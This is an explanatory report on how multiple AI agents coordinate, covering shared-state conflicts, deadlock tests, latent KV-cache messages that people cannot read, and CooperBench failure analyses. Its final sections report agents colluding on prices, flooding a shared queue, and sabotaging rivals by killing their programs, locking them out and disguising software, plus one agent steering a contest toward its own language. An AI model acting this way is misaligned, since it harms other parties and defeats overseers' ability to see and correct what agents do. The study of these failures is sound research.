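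Version numbers are another way to catch conflicts. Each entry's number goes up with every change, and the record accepts a new value only if the writer had read the latest version. It would have rejected the hotel agent's $500, because the agent had read version 1 and the entry was already at version 2. But by then the agent would already have booked the room. Before an action that is hard to undo, such as a booking, an agent has to reserve the money.

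Developers can also give each agent its own copy of the files and merge the copies later. Yang and colleagues cite results from CAID, a coding system in which agents with separate copies and checks at the merge scored 63.3%. Agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly below a single agent's 57.2%. But separate copies only postpone some conflicts. Git compares lines of text, so it can combine two edits without reporting a conflict and produce a program that doesn't run.

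Mergeable data types, known as CRDTs, ensure that all copies of a record eventually agree. A mergeable budget would store each agent's spending instead of a running total. It would combine −$600 and −$500 without losing either update and show a balance of −$100, but the agents would still have overspent. The conference slides for *Position* say more generally that copies can agree and still break a rule of the application.

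Lyu and colleagues compared several remedies on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. Agents without controls were fast but passed only 13% of trials. With locks, there were 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents were only 1.04 times as fast as when they ran one after another. Letting agents work freely and restarting any whose information had changed was 0.93 times as fast as running them one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

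Their own system, CoAgent, relies on the model's judgment. When one agent changes something that another has read, the software notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. In the cluster example, agent B would need to correct one field of its trial copy. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens, and its success rate stayed within 5% of theirs.

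CoAgent ranks the agents at the start and sends notifications of changes only from earlier agents to later ones. Notifying every agent of every change could keep them updating forever. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both start at 8, and one agent has to set $x$ to half of $y$ while another has to set $y$ to half of $x$. If each agent updated its value whenever it heard of a change, both values would keep shrinking. With the ranking, the first agent sets $x$ to 4, the second sets $y$ to 2, and they stop.

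CoAgent's guarantee holds only if agents judge the notifications correctly. In 5% of trials, an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, misjudged whether a notification was relevant. A more capable model could presumably make fewer of these errors, but it would still need the notification.

### Five philosophers and five forks

In 1965, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised a standard test for deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, they all wait forever for the one on their right.

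Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested five language models on the dining philosophers problem. In each game, copies of the same model played all the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher could take a fork, release its forks or wait. A game counted as a deadlock if all the forks were in use and nobody could eat, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. When the philosophers moved simultaneously and couldn't communicate, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Philosophers that moved at random deadlocked in only 13% of games. Philosophers need to make different moves to avoid deadlock, but copies of one model tend to make the same move.

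The researchers then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the highest rate.

| Condition | Games ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 0% |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at random | 0% |
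| Philosophers move one at a time | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

In a single round, all the philosophers announce their plans at once and cannot respond to a clash. With three rounds, they can revise their plans after reading the others', and they did what they said they would in 76% of cases. The rule about even and odd numbers worked equally well without any messages. The philosophers have this convention from the start, so none of them needs to know what the others are doing.

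Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome. The evidence for the protocol's effect is strong, even with only 20 or 30 games per condition, but ruling out capability goes too far. When the philosophers moved one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of games and Grok 4.1 in 25%, while the other three models never did. The improvement with ten philosophers may also be partly due to the definition of deadlock, which requires all ten forks to be in use at once. Random players deadlocked less often in the larger group too.

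### Agreeing before acting

Agents can coordinate without several rounds of discussion before every step. *CoAct* proposes separating actions that change something other agents can see, such as making a booking, from actions that don't, such as running a search. Agents search and calculate independently and post short messages to a shared memory about anything relevant, but they decide together on any action that would change the common environment. Under this scheme, the flight and hotel agents could look up prices at the same time but would have to agree on each purchase.

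In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, teams using CoAct did better than a single agent, agents working in parallel without communicating, and teams that communicated without a fixed structure. They also used tokens more efficiently than teams that discussed freely. Adding agents beyond a small team did not always improve results, and neither did switching to a more capable model.

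## Does the shared format have to be readable by people?

Prove2Me's cards and the flight and hotel agents' budget consist of words, code and numbers that a person can open and check. Two language models can exchange information without a readable format. Latent communication, which sends a model's internal numbers instead of text, can save a lot of time, but people can't read the messages directly.

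### What a model has before it writes a word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Researchers call the revised vectors hidden activations or hidden states. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks a single token. If it gave "flight" 55% and "train" 40%, the output "flight" doesn't show another model that the choice was close.

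Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, argue that a model loses information even before that choice. The middle layers hold facts about the people and things in the text, and the last layers drop whatever doesn't help to predict the next word. The receiving model has to rebuild the rest from the words. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate that one hidden state of Qwen3-4B could hold as much information as about 236 tokens of text. That is a theoretical capacity, and the receiving model may use very little of it.

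As a model processes text, it also stores two vectors for each token at every layer, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. These stored vectors are called the key-value cache, or KV cache.

### Sending a single vector

Ramesh and Li's method sends only one vector. Model A processes its prompt up to layer 26 and stops. Model B processes its own prompt up to the same layer, replaces its last token's vector with A's, and carries on to write an answer. If the two models' vectors differ too much, a matrix can convert one kind into the other. Ramesh and Li trained their matrix on 3,072 ordinary sentences.

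They tried this on two games. In one, A reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and B has to say which country Alice is in. In the other, A reads news about three companies and B has to choose one to invest in. These are the results for two copies of Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Countries | Investments |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 2% | 54.3% |
| Text message | 77% | 85.7% |
| One vector | 83% | 95.7% |
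| Solo baseline | 86% | 100% |

Ramesh and Li also had a smaller Llama model pass a vector to a larger one on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Without the matrix, this method beat a text debate on five tests and tied on one, using less than a quarter of the computation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored 64% and the debate scored 75%. A single vector may be too little to convey a calculation with several steps, even if it is enough to convey a country.

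### Merging two caches

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, C2C, that works on the whole KV cache. Both models read the same question. Software matches up their tokens and layers, and a trained network called a fuser uses both caches to compute a correction, which it adds to the receiving model's cache. A gate at each layer controls whether the correction is applied. The receiving model then answers as usual.

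Each pair of models needs its own fuser, which Fu and colleagues trained on 500,000 general examples without changing the models. One fuser has 478 million parameters, compared with 596 million in the receiver, Qwen3-0.6B.

That receiver scored 35.5% alone on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, 41.0% with a text message from Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 42.9% with C2C. Each question took 1.52 seconds with text and 0.40 seconds with C2C, mainly because the sender no longer had to write a message of roughly 80 tokens.

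Most of C2C's improvement didn't depend on having a different model as the sender. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, C2C still achieved about 86% of its average gain over the receiver working alone. A second pass through the question and a large trained add-on evidently help, whichever model is the sender.

### Reasoning without words

In LatentMAS, which Zou and colleagues built, agents also reason in vectors. An agent takes its last hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix that makes it resemble an ordinary input, and feeds it back in instead of choosing a token. It does this up to 80 times, then passes its entire KV cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. A planner, a critic and a refiner work this way, and only the final solver writes text. The system needs no training because all the agents run the same model.

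With Qwen3-14B, the results compared with a team that used text were:

| Test | Accuracy, text → latent | Text tokens per question | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 93.8% → 95.2% | 3,324 → 644 | 3,729 → 1,952 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 80.3% → 80.7% | 3,444 → 1,841 | 4,142 → 1,420 |
| Python programming (HumanEval+) | 81.1% → 86.5% | 5,934 → 2,042 | 4,062 → 1,285 |
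| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 95.9% → 95.6% | 2,985 → 426 | 5,125 → 1,136 |

The savings are large and consistent, but the accuracy gains are mostly small and may not come from the latent channel. In one variant, Qwen3-8B agents reasoned in text and passed on only their caches. They scored 90.1% on GSM8K and 71.2% on MedQA, while the team that used text throughout scored 92.3% and 75.0%.

LatentMAS doesn't suit every model either. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on OLMo3-7B-Think, where it averaged 55.1% over five tests, compared with 73.9% for text. Their own method averaged 76.7% on the same model. In that method, the sender writes a message but transmits the hidden states behind its last 64 tokens. The method rotates these states to line up with the input vectors for the same words, and shrinks them because hidden states can be much longer than input vectors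 (about 140 times as long in Qwen3-4B).

### Building a message from weighted words

The method in *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) beat LatentMAS in all six direct comparisons and StateBridge in four. Its sender reasons in blends of tokens, such as 60% "flight" and 40% "train". For each of its last 400 steps, it sends the blend, which covers at most ten tokens. It also sends a list of 32 tokens, each scored by how strongly a middle layer inclines the model to output it. The receiver looks up its own vectors for all these tokens and rebuilds the message from them. Only the tokens have to correspond, so the two models' vectors can have different lengths.

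When Qwen3-8B sent messages to Qwen3-4B, J-Comm scored 1.3 to 8.6 points higher than text on all seven tests and generated 19% to 75% fewer text tokens. The biggest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy was 45.96% with text and 54.55% with J-Comm.

That comparison favored J-Comm. On GPQA-Diamond, the text sender was limited to 4,096 tokens, while the latent sender could take up to 32,768 steps, so longer thinking could explain part of the gain. The token counts also leave out the latent steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sender's computation is still a large part of the total.

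### Does the receiver use what it gets?

Most of these tests give both agents the same question, so a receiver could ignore the message and still answer correctly. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, checked by swapping messages between questions. They gave the sender four made-up facts, each pairing an invented name with an invented word, and asked the receiver which of the four names went with a particular word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also tested KVComm, a method that sends the cache from only some of a model's layers. All the receivers in this table were Qwen3-8B:

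| Method | Correct message | Message from another question | Facts in the receiver's prompt as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 99.8% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS delivered the facts perfectly. When the receiver was given a message from a different question, accuracy fell below chance because the receiver usually gave the answer that fitted the wrong facts. C2C delivered no facts that Cheng and colleagues could detect. Its fuser learned from examples in which both models had read the same text, so training may never have required it to carry a fact the receiver lacked.

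The pattern changed on ordinary tests, where the receiver could work out the answer alone. Qwen3-8B with LatentMAS scored 93.68% on GSM8K both with the correct message and with a message about a different problem. On MedQA, a wrong message changed the score by only 0.4 points, but a cache filled with zeros lowered it by 14.7 points. Comparing the correct message only with a blank one would have greatly overstated the value of the message's content.

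In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found more mixed results on harder maths problems. LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points on 60 problems, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message was about a different problem. Qwen3-8B gained 10 points on 40 problems, and 8.1 of those remained when the message was about a different problem.

So some latent messages carry information that the receiver couldn't have inferred, as the two-bit task requires. But a higher benchmark score is poor evidence that a message carries such information, because the score can rise without the receiver using anything specific to the question.

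### Private codes and new partners

Agents passed numbers to each other long before language models did. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a training method called differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL. In ordinary trial-and-error learning, a sender finds out whether the team succeeded but not how its message should have been different. DIAL connects the sender's output directly to the receiver's input during training. If $L$ is the receiver's error, $m$ the message and $\theta$ the sender's adjustable values, the training software can compute

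$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor measures how a slightly higher or lower message would have changed the error, and the second shows how to make the sender produce such a message. After training, the software rounds each message to one of the permitted symbols.

This is an efficient way to develop a code, but as with self-play in Hanabi, separately trained pairs can end up with different codes. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) tested DIAL and three other methods by pairing agents from separate training runs. All four methods did badly, especially when the partners had learned by different methods.

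A code can work between agents that have never interacted if something in the task singles it out. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), some meanings come up more often than others, and some signals take more effort to send. Two agents could then independently conclude that the signal that takes the least effort should stand for the most common meaning.

Training in larger groups may also help. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) reports that agents that communicate by sketching become easier for outsiders to understand as their training group grows. But Hu and colleagues found that agents trained in a population didn't play Hanabi well with strangers. A group can settle on an arbitrary code just as a pair can.

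Latent communication between language models avoids this problem in several ways. LatentMAS uses copies of one model, which already share the same internal representations. C2C trains a translator for each pair of models. J-Comm relies on tokens that are in both models' vocabularies. Like text, all three need something in place before the agents first communicate, but many more models already have text in common.

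Messages can cross between model families, with uneven results. With a Llama model as the sender and a Qwen model as the receiver, C2C beat text by about 4 points on average over four tests. J-Comm from Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.2-3B produced 75 correct answers out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 73 for text and 40 for the Llama model alone. Ramesh and Li passed a vector from a Qwen model to Gemma-2-2B, which then scored 73.0% on writing biographies, well above the 49.3% from a text debate but below the 83.0% Gemma scored alone.

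*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) also reports transferring information from Mistral to Qwen by aligning their caches. *XBridge* (2026) finds that such bridges between model families convey the general context but tend to lose names, numbers and rare words. An agent needs these details to call a function, book a flight or stay within a budget.

### A record that people can check

If agents communicate in text, a log of their messages contains everything they told each other. Khatua and colleagues could trace the `groupby` failure to one wrong value in a status message. If the agents had exchanged caches instead, the person responsible for them would have known that the merged code was wrong. But without a readable message, that person would have struggled to tell whether agent 2 had misreported the default or agent 1 had misunderstood it.

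Ordinary software needs readable records too. A schema can reject a record with a missing field, Git can detect that two agents claimed the same task, and Lean can check a proof, but none of them can run these checks on a model's hidden state. It is also hard to hold an agent to a promise that exists only as a vector.

The main argument against requiring text is speed. LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as text-based communication on average, and in a system with many hand-offs the delays add up. People also can't read most of what a thousand agents write to one another, but they can search the text after a failure or have another model look through it, and neither works well on a cache.

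Latent messages have practical drawbacks. A KV cache for Qwen3-8B takes up about 147 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. Sending a 10,000-token context therefore means moving about 1.5 gigabytes, while the same context as text would take up tens of kilobytes. The methods also need access to a model's internals, which companies don't usually give to outside developers. The experiments here used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

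Fu and colleagues suggest that sending no text could protect private information. But the lack of readable text also makes mistakes hard to trace, and the information stays private only as long as nobody learns to decode the cache.

Software might be able to translate latent messages for people. Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" to LatentMAS, in which each agent writes a text alongside its latent thoughts. They checked 100 of these texts by hand. The text was right in 77 of the 80 cases where the agents' final answer was right, and it contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong.

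That makes the text a useful warning sign but not a translation of the latent thoughts, because the agent produces the two separately from the same context. They could easily be right or wrong together because some problems are harder than others, and if only the latent thoughts went wrong, the text might not show it. Writing the text also takes much of the time that latent communication saves.

J-Comm's messages are easier to inspect because they consist of scored tokens. For one medical question about a faulty protein, the right concept, "apoptosis" (programmed cell death), appeared at 68 of the message's 400 positions, although neither the question nor the answer choices used the word. But the receiver also answered correctly when Wang and colleagues replaced those scores with ones from a different question, so the word wasn't necessary for the answer. Tokens containing "apopt" made up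 only about 1% of the total score, so a person who picked out the sensible words would be reading a small part of the message.

Other attempts recover even less. *HyLaT* (2026), which combines latent messages with text, finds that its vectors cluster by subject. An observer could perhaps tell that a message was about medicine, but not what it asserted.

A mixed format still seems the most sensible option for agents that have to account for what they do. XBridge improved communication between model families by sending selected words alongside its vectors. The same division could help human readers if agents put exact values, decisions and promises in text and used vectors for intermediate reasoning. But the receiving agent would have to treat the text as binding. Otherwise, an agent could write "budget: $400" in the log while its partner acted on a different figure in the vectors, and the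 log would mislead anyone who needed to check it.

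## What goes wrong when agents cannot tell what the others are doing?

The `groupby` task is one of 652 in CooperBench, a benchmark Khatua and colleagues published in January 2026. In each task, two coding agents add different features to the same version of an open-source library. The features average 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features to confirm that the features could coexist. The agents' goals are therefore always compatible, but their edits often clash. Even the reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77% of tasks.

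Each agent works in its own container, an isolated copy of the files and tools, and reads only the description of its own feature. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. The researchers then merge the two sets of edits and run the tests for both features. If the edits clash in trivial ways, such as formatting, a small trained model resolves them. In the solo baseline, one agent gets both descriptions and writes both features.

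### One agent does better than two

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two | Two as a share of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 73% |

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents solved just over a quarter of the tasks, little more than half as many as one agent working alone. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

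Unlike either agent in a pair, a solo agent can see all the code and has read both descriptions. To find out which advantage matters more, researchers would need to test a third condition in which both agents read both descriptions but still work in separate containers.

Weak coding skills explain only some of the failures. In the conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers working under the same constraints solved about nine tasks in ten, while the agents solved three in ten. So messages and separate workspaces are enough for people, who probably also bring habits from years of working on shared code.

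### Messages prevented conflicts, not failures

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages. With Git's ordinary merge, messages clearly helped the strongest models. GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But software could easily fix most of the clashes. When the researchers also let the merge keep both agents' lines wherever they clashed, and had the small model clean up what remained, GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% with or without messages. Claude pairs solved 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without. The averages across the five models were 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without.

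GPT-5 pairs therefore solved more than a quarter of the tasks without communicating. For those tasks, their own instructions, the existing code and the merge software provided everything they needed.

Agents that could message each other spent up to 20% of their steps on plans, questions and updates. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for the rest. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing on where to edit but neglect what to build.

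The instructions may have partly caused that. The prompt told agents to share their approach early, but its specific requirements were to prevent merge conflicts, divide files by line range and send a final status message. It didn't require them to agree on default values or on how the two features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues report that refining the prompt brought only marginal gains, but their changes targeted overlapping edits, missing status messages and agents that treated coordination as optional. A prompt that covered how the features should behave might have helped more.

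### The photo that didn't rotate

In one failed task, two agents had to change a function that loads images. Agent A was adding a step that rotates a photo according to the orientation the camera recorded, while Agent B was adding one that crops the photo around its centre. The order matters because cropping before rotating can give a different result.

1. Agent A set out the order. The function would load the image, rotate it, apply B's crop and then convert the colours.
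2. Agent B replied that its crop came after A's rotation and before the colour conversion, as agreed.
3. Both agents announced that they expected no conflicts.
4. Git merged the two branches without reporting a conflict.
5. The merged function contained the crop but not the rotation. A test that checked the image's dimensions failed because the width and height were the wrong way round.

The agents had shared their plans and understood them the same way, but neither could see the merged function. Another message from A saying that the rotation was in place wouldn't have helped much, since B had no way to check it. The agents needed to run the combined code before finishing.

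Other pairs failed because they didn't share even basic information. Two agents working on the image library Pillow sent each other no messages, and their merged code crashed on loading because two files each needed the other to load first. Either agent could have told the other which files it planned to import.

In a third case, an agent received the information but did not act on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent that was already writing a definition and warned its partner, partly in capital letters, not to add it. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that definition. Its version was wrong and ended up in the merged code.

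### Which failures come from missing information?

Khatua and colleagues sorted the failures into ten symptoms. They developed the list by reading failed runs, then had GPT-5 label all of them. Its labels matched human experts' labels in 48 of 50 sampled runs. Repetitive status messages accounted for 14.7% of the labels. Other symptoms include duplicated work, incompatible designs, unanswered questions, broken promises and claims that a partner can't check.

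Symptoms don't show why a pair failed, so the researchers also read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | Share | What happened | Did the partner lack information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly explained what it was doing, and the other worked as though it weren't. | No, although it often couldn't check what it had heard. |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised. | Yes. It couldn't see that the work was missing. |
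| Communication | 26% | Agents didn't share plans or left questions unanswered. | Yes |

By this count, unreadable state contributed to just over half of the failures. The estimate is rough because the 42% comes from 50 runs and has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The split also depends on how the researchers interpreted each run.

Khatua and colleagues attribute all three causes to partial observability, meaning that each agent sees only part of the situation. This seems too broad for the largest cause, where the agent had already received the relevant fact. They suggest that partial observability could still matter there because developers train models to distrust unsupported claims, which is sensible when a user might be lying. An agent trained this way may discount a partner's report about a branch it can't open. If so, evidence such as a pasted function signature would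 help where a plain statement doesn't. They haven't tested this explanation.

### Newer models, and teams that can see the code

The models in the January paper date from 2025. The benchmark's developers have since tested GPT-5.5, and CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compares several ways of organising two agents on the same 50 tasks.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Two agents with messages only | 13 |
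| One agent | 24 |
| Two agents with a shared Git repository | 28 |
| A lead and a helper with a shared task list and scratchpad | 31 |
| The same team without the task list | 20 |
| The same team without the scratchpad | 15 |

When they could only exchange messages, two GPT-5.5 agents solved about half as many tasks as one agent, much like the GPT-5 pairs. Giving the agents a way to share their work closed the gap. The scratchpad mattered most because the team used it to pass code. Without it, the team still had a lead, a task list and messages, but solved only half as many tasks. A set of standard request and response messages didn't help, as the team solved slightly more tasks (35) without it.

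Differences of three or four tasks mean little here. On the full benchmark, CooperBench (2026) reports 56% for one agent, 51% for two with shared Git and 61% for the full team, so shared Git's small advantage over the solo agent disappeared. Better information only partly explains the team's advantage. After the helper finishes, the team's lead agent spends about two extra minutes combining the two features and rerunning tests, a job that isn't assigned to either agent in the pairs with shared Git.

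Shared Git also caused a new kind of failure. In 32% of pairs, the two agents pulled each other's changes and submitted identical code containing only one agent's feature, even though each could see the other's work.

Agents can also see a partner's state by working in turns. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), the second agent starts from the first one's finished code. In 28 tasks, agents taking turns broke no features that a solo agent got right, while agents working in parallel broke seven in 28. On 14 tasks with closely linked features, the second agent often broke the first one's feature. When each agent left a test that the next one had to pass, the number of tasks solved rose from five to eight, and every gain came from a feature that the second agent had previously broken. On two other sets of tasks, where this problem was rare or absent, the team solved one fewer task in each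 set when it used the tests.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, also report that ordinary pairs did worse than a single agent, which solved 26 of 47 tasks. Pairs solved 28 when they used the paper's own system, which turns rules that agents propose, such as having a partner review any interface change, into checks that the software enforces. Across the whole benchmark, the system solved 371 of the 469 tasks left after Du and colleagues excluded 183 as broken. If those excluded tasks are faulty, the January success rates are too low for both single agents and pairs, but the gap between them would remain because both attempted the same tasks.

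The benchmark *AsynCodeBench* (2026) also finds a persistent gap between how well agents code alone and how well they code together. It reports that a team can pass the usual tests with some coordination problems unresolved.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

CooperBench covers one kind of work in one arrangement. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, covers a wider range and introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators built the first version by studying five multi-agent frameworks across 150 tasks, and they identified 14 types of failure. The dataset later grew to 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) explains that a language model labelled these runs.

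Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, puts the labelling model's accuracy at 94% when compared with human experts. The frameworks failed in 41% to 87% of runs. Adding up the percentages he lists for each type gives these totals:

- Problems in the system's design, such as agents that repeat steps or disobey the task's specification, made up 44% of failures.
- Problems between agents made up 32%.
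- Problems with checking the work or deciding when to stop made up the remaining 24%.

The 32% covers six types of failure, and not all of them happen because agents can't read one another. *ToMAS* (2026) suggests otherwise by describing the whole category as a failure to track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions.

| Failure between agents | Share of all failures | Does unreadable state explain it? |
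|---|---|---|
| An agent's actions don't match its reasoning | 13.2% | No, but a partner that relied on the stated reasoning would be misled. |
| The conversation drifts from the task | 7.4% | No |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Sometimes. The missing fact may concern the task or another agent. |
| The conversation restarts and loses its context | 2.2% | Partly. The agents lose information they once shared. |
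| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% | No. It had the information. |
| An agent withholds information | 0.85% | Yes |

Only the last type clearly means that one agent couldn't learn what another knew. Adding the two doubtful types brings the total to about 10% of all failures, less than a third of the category. A few failures listed under system design might also belong here. For example, 12.4% involve agents that don't realise when to stop, and some of those agents may not have known that another had finished the job.

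These figures probably understate the problem for agents that work apart. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the systems behind MAST share a workspace and an orchestrator, a program that directs all the agents. Their agents can already see much of one another's work. The paper proposes a separate taxonomy for agents that keep private information and act for different people, including some failure types with no counterpart in MAST. CooperBench's pairs of agents fall between these two settings because they have private workspaces but a common aim.

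The percentages also don't show which failures matter most, because a team may recover from a common failure but not from a rare one. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents that investigate technical faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents approved a faulty result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, the largest gap for any type of failure.

Experiments that deliberately cause a failure give better evidence about its effects. Meiklejohn describes one, MAS-FIRE, which inserts 15 kinds of fault into working teams of agents. When the fault was memory loss, teams whose agents read from a shared pool of messages had a 25% advantage, presumably because an agent could look up what it had forgotten.

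### 2.4 million requests

Missing information may be only part of the problem when agents compete for something scarce, because they can't all succeed, as the agents in CooperBench in principle could. In one experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other means of coordinating, and soon wrote background programs that checked up to 30 times a second whether their jobs could run. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

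The agents plainly lacked useful information, such as how many jobs were waiting and whose turn it was. But better information might not have stopped them. Suppose the system picks requests at random, and agent $i$ sends $r_i$ requests per second. Its share of the accepted jobs is then

$$\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

If ten agents each send one request per second, each gets 10% of the capacity. An agent that speeds up to 30 requests per second while the rest stay at one gets 30/39, or 77%. If all ten speed up, each gets 10% again, with 30 times the traffic. An agent gets a larger share by sending more requests whatever the others are doing, so it would still have a reason to flood the system even if it knew everyone's rate exactly.

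Under these assumptions, the agents need a rule that limits requests and a reason to obey it. A shared list of waiting jobs might be enough if they cared about the total number of jobs completed, but if each cares only about its own jobs, somebody has to enforce the limit. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, and expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' prompts and motives and on the underlying model. Anthropic doesn't report running the job-queue experiment with such a forum, so we can only infer how much of the flood of requests was due to missing information.

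Anthropic presents the flood as another effect of agents behaving alike, as 18 of them did when they chose the same branch name.

Agents that want the same outcome can coordinate without messages if they can see one another's actions. Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight competing sellers. With a private channel, the sellers began colluding almost immediately. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Each seller gained by avoiding a price war and could see all the information it needed on the board. In the job queue, by contrast, an agent that held back would only have left more room for the others.

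### Three agents, one server

Anthropic's other experiment combined missing information with goals that really were incompatible. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared server, in another programming language. Each had a different target language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

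The agents soon noticed that something kept undoing their work. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another by stopping rival programs, locking other agents out of the server and disguising their own software. The attacks became more aggressive as the runs went on.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. Some ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when the agents agreed on a truce. The rest never settled.

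| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled. |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours. |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours. In some, one agent won by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, in some cases after an agent had first used force. |

A note on the server saying that two other agents had instructions to use different languages would have let the agents understand the interference without assuming hostility. In many of the runs that ended well, agents wrote such notes in text files or in the descriptions of their code changes. They apologised, removed their harmful software and asked for a person to decide.

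No note could have let all three agents finish, though, because each had to replace the same program with a version in a different language. Even with a truce, at least two would not carry out their instructions. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The agent working in Rust knew what the others wanted and used that knowledge to win, looking for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

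Mythos 5 agents found out enough about the others to make peace in nearly every run, on a server where Sonnet 4.6 agents mostly kept fighting. Missing information can't explain the difference, because every model started with the same instructions and knew equally little about the others. Anthropic attributes the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. It adds that capability alone doesn't produce restraint, since the Mythos models were often quick to lock others out before negotiating.

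Separating the effects of conflicting goals and missing information within one model would take further runs. In one set, agents with incompatible goals would learn about one another at the start, and if they still fought, conflicting goals would be the main cause. In another, agents would start out unaware of one another but have compatible goals, such as rewriting different parts of the program. Missing information would be the main cause if those agents fought. CooperBench resembles the second set, and nothing like sabotage appears among its ten symptoms, but its agents worked in separate containers and had little opportunity to interfere with one another.

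Conflicting goals can also keep agents from knowing what the others are doing. If one agent disguises its software as a rival's, any agent that checks which programs are running on the server will draw the wrong conclusion. Agents could also mislead each other through a shared task list if they could write whatever they liked in it.

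## Why can coordination fail when every state is reported?

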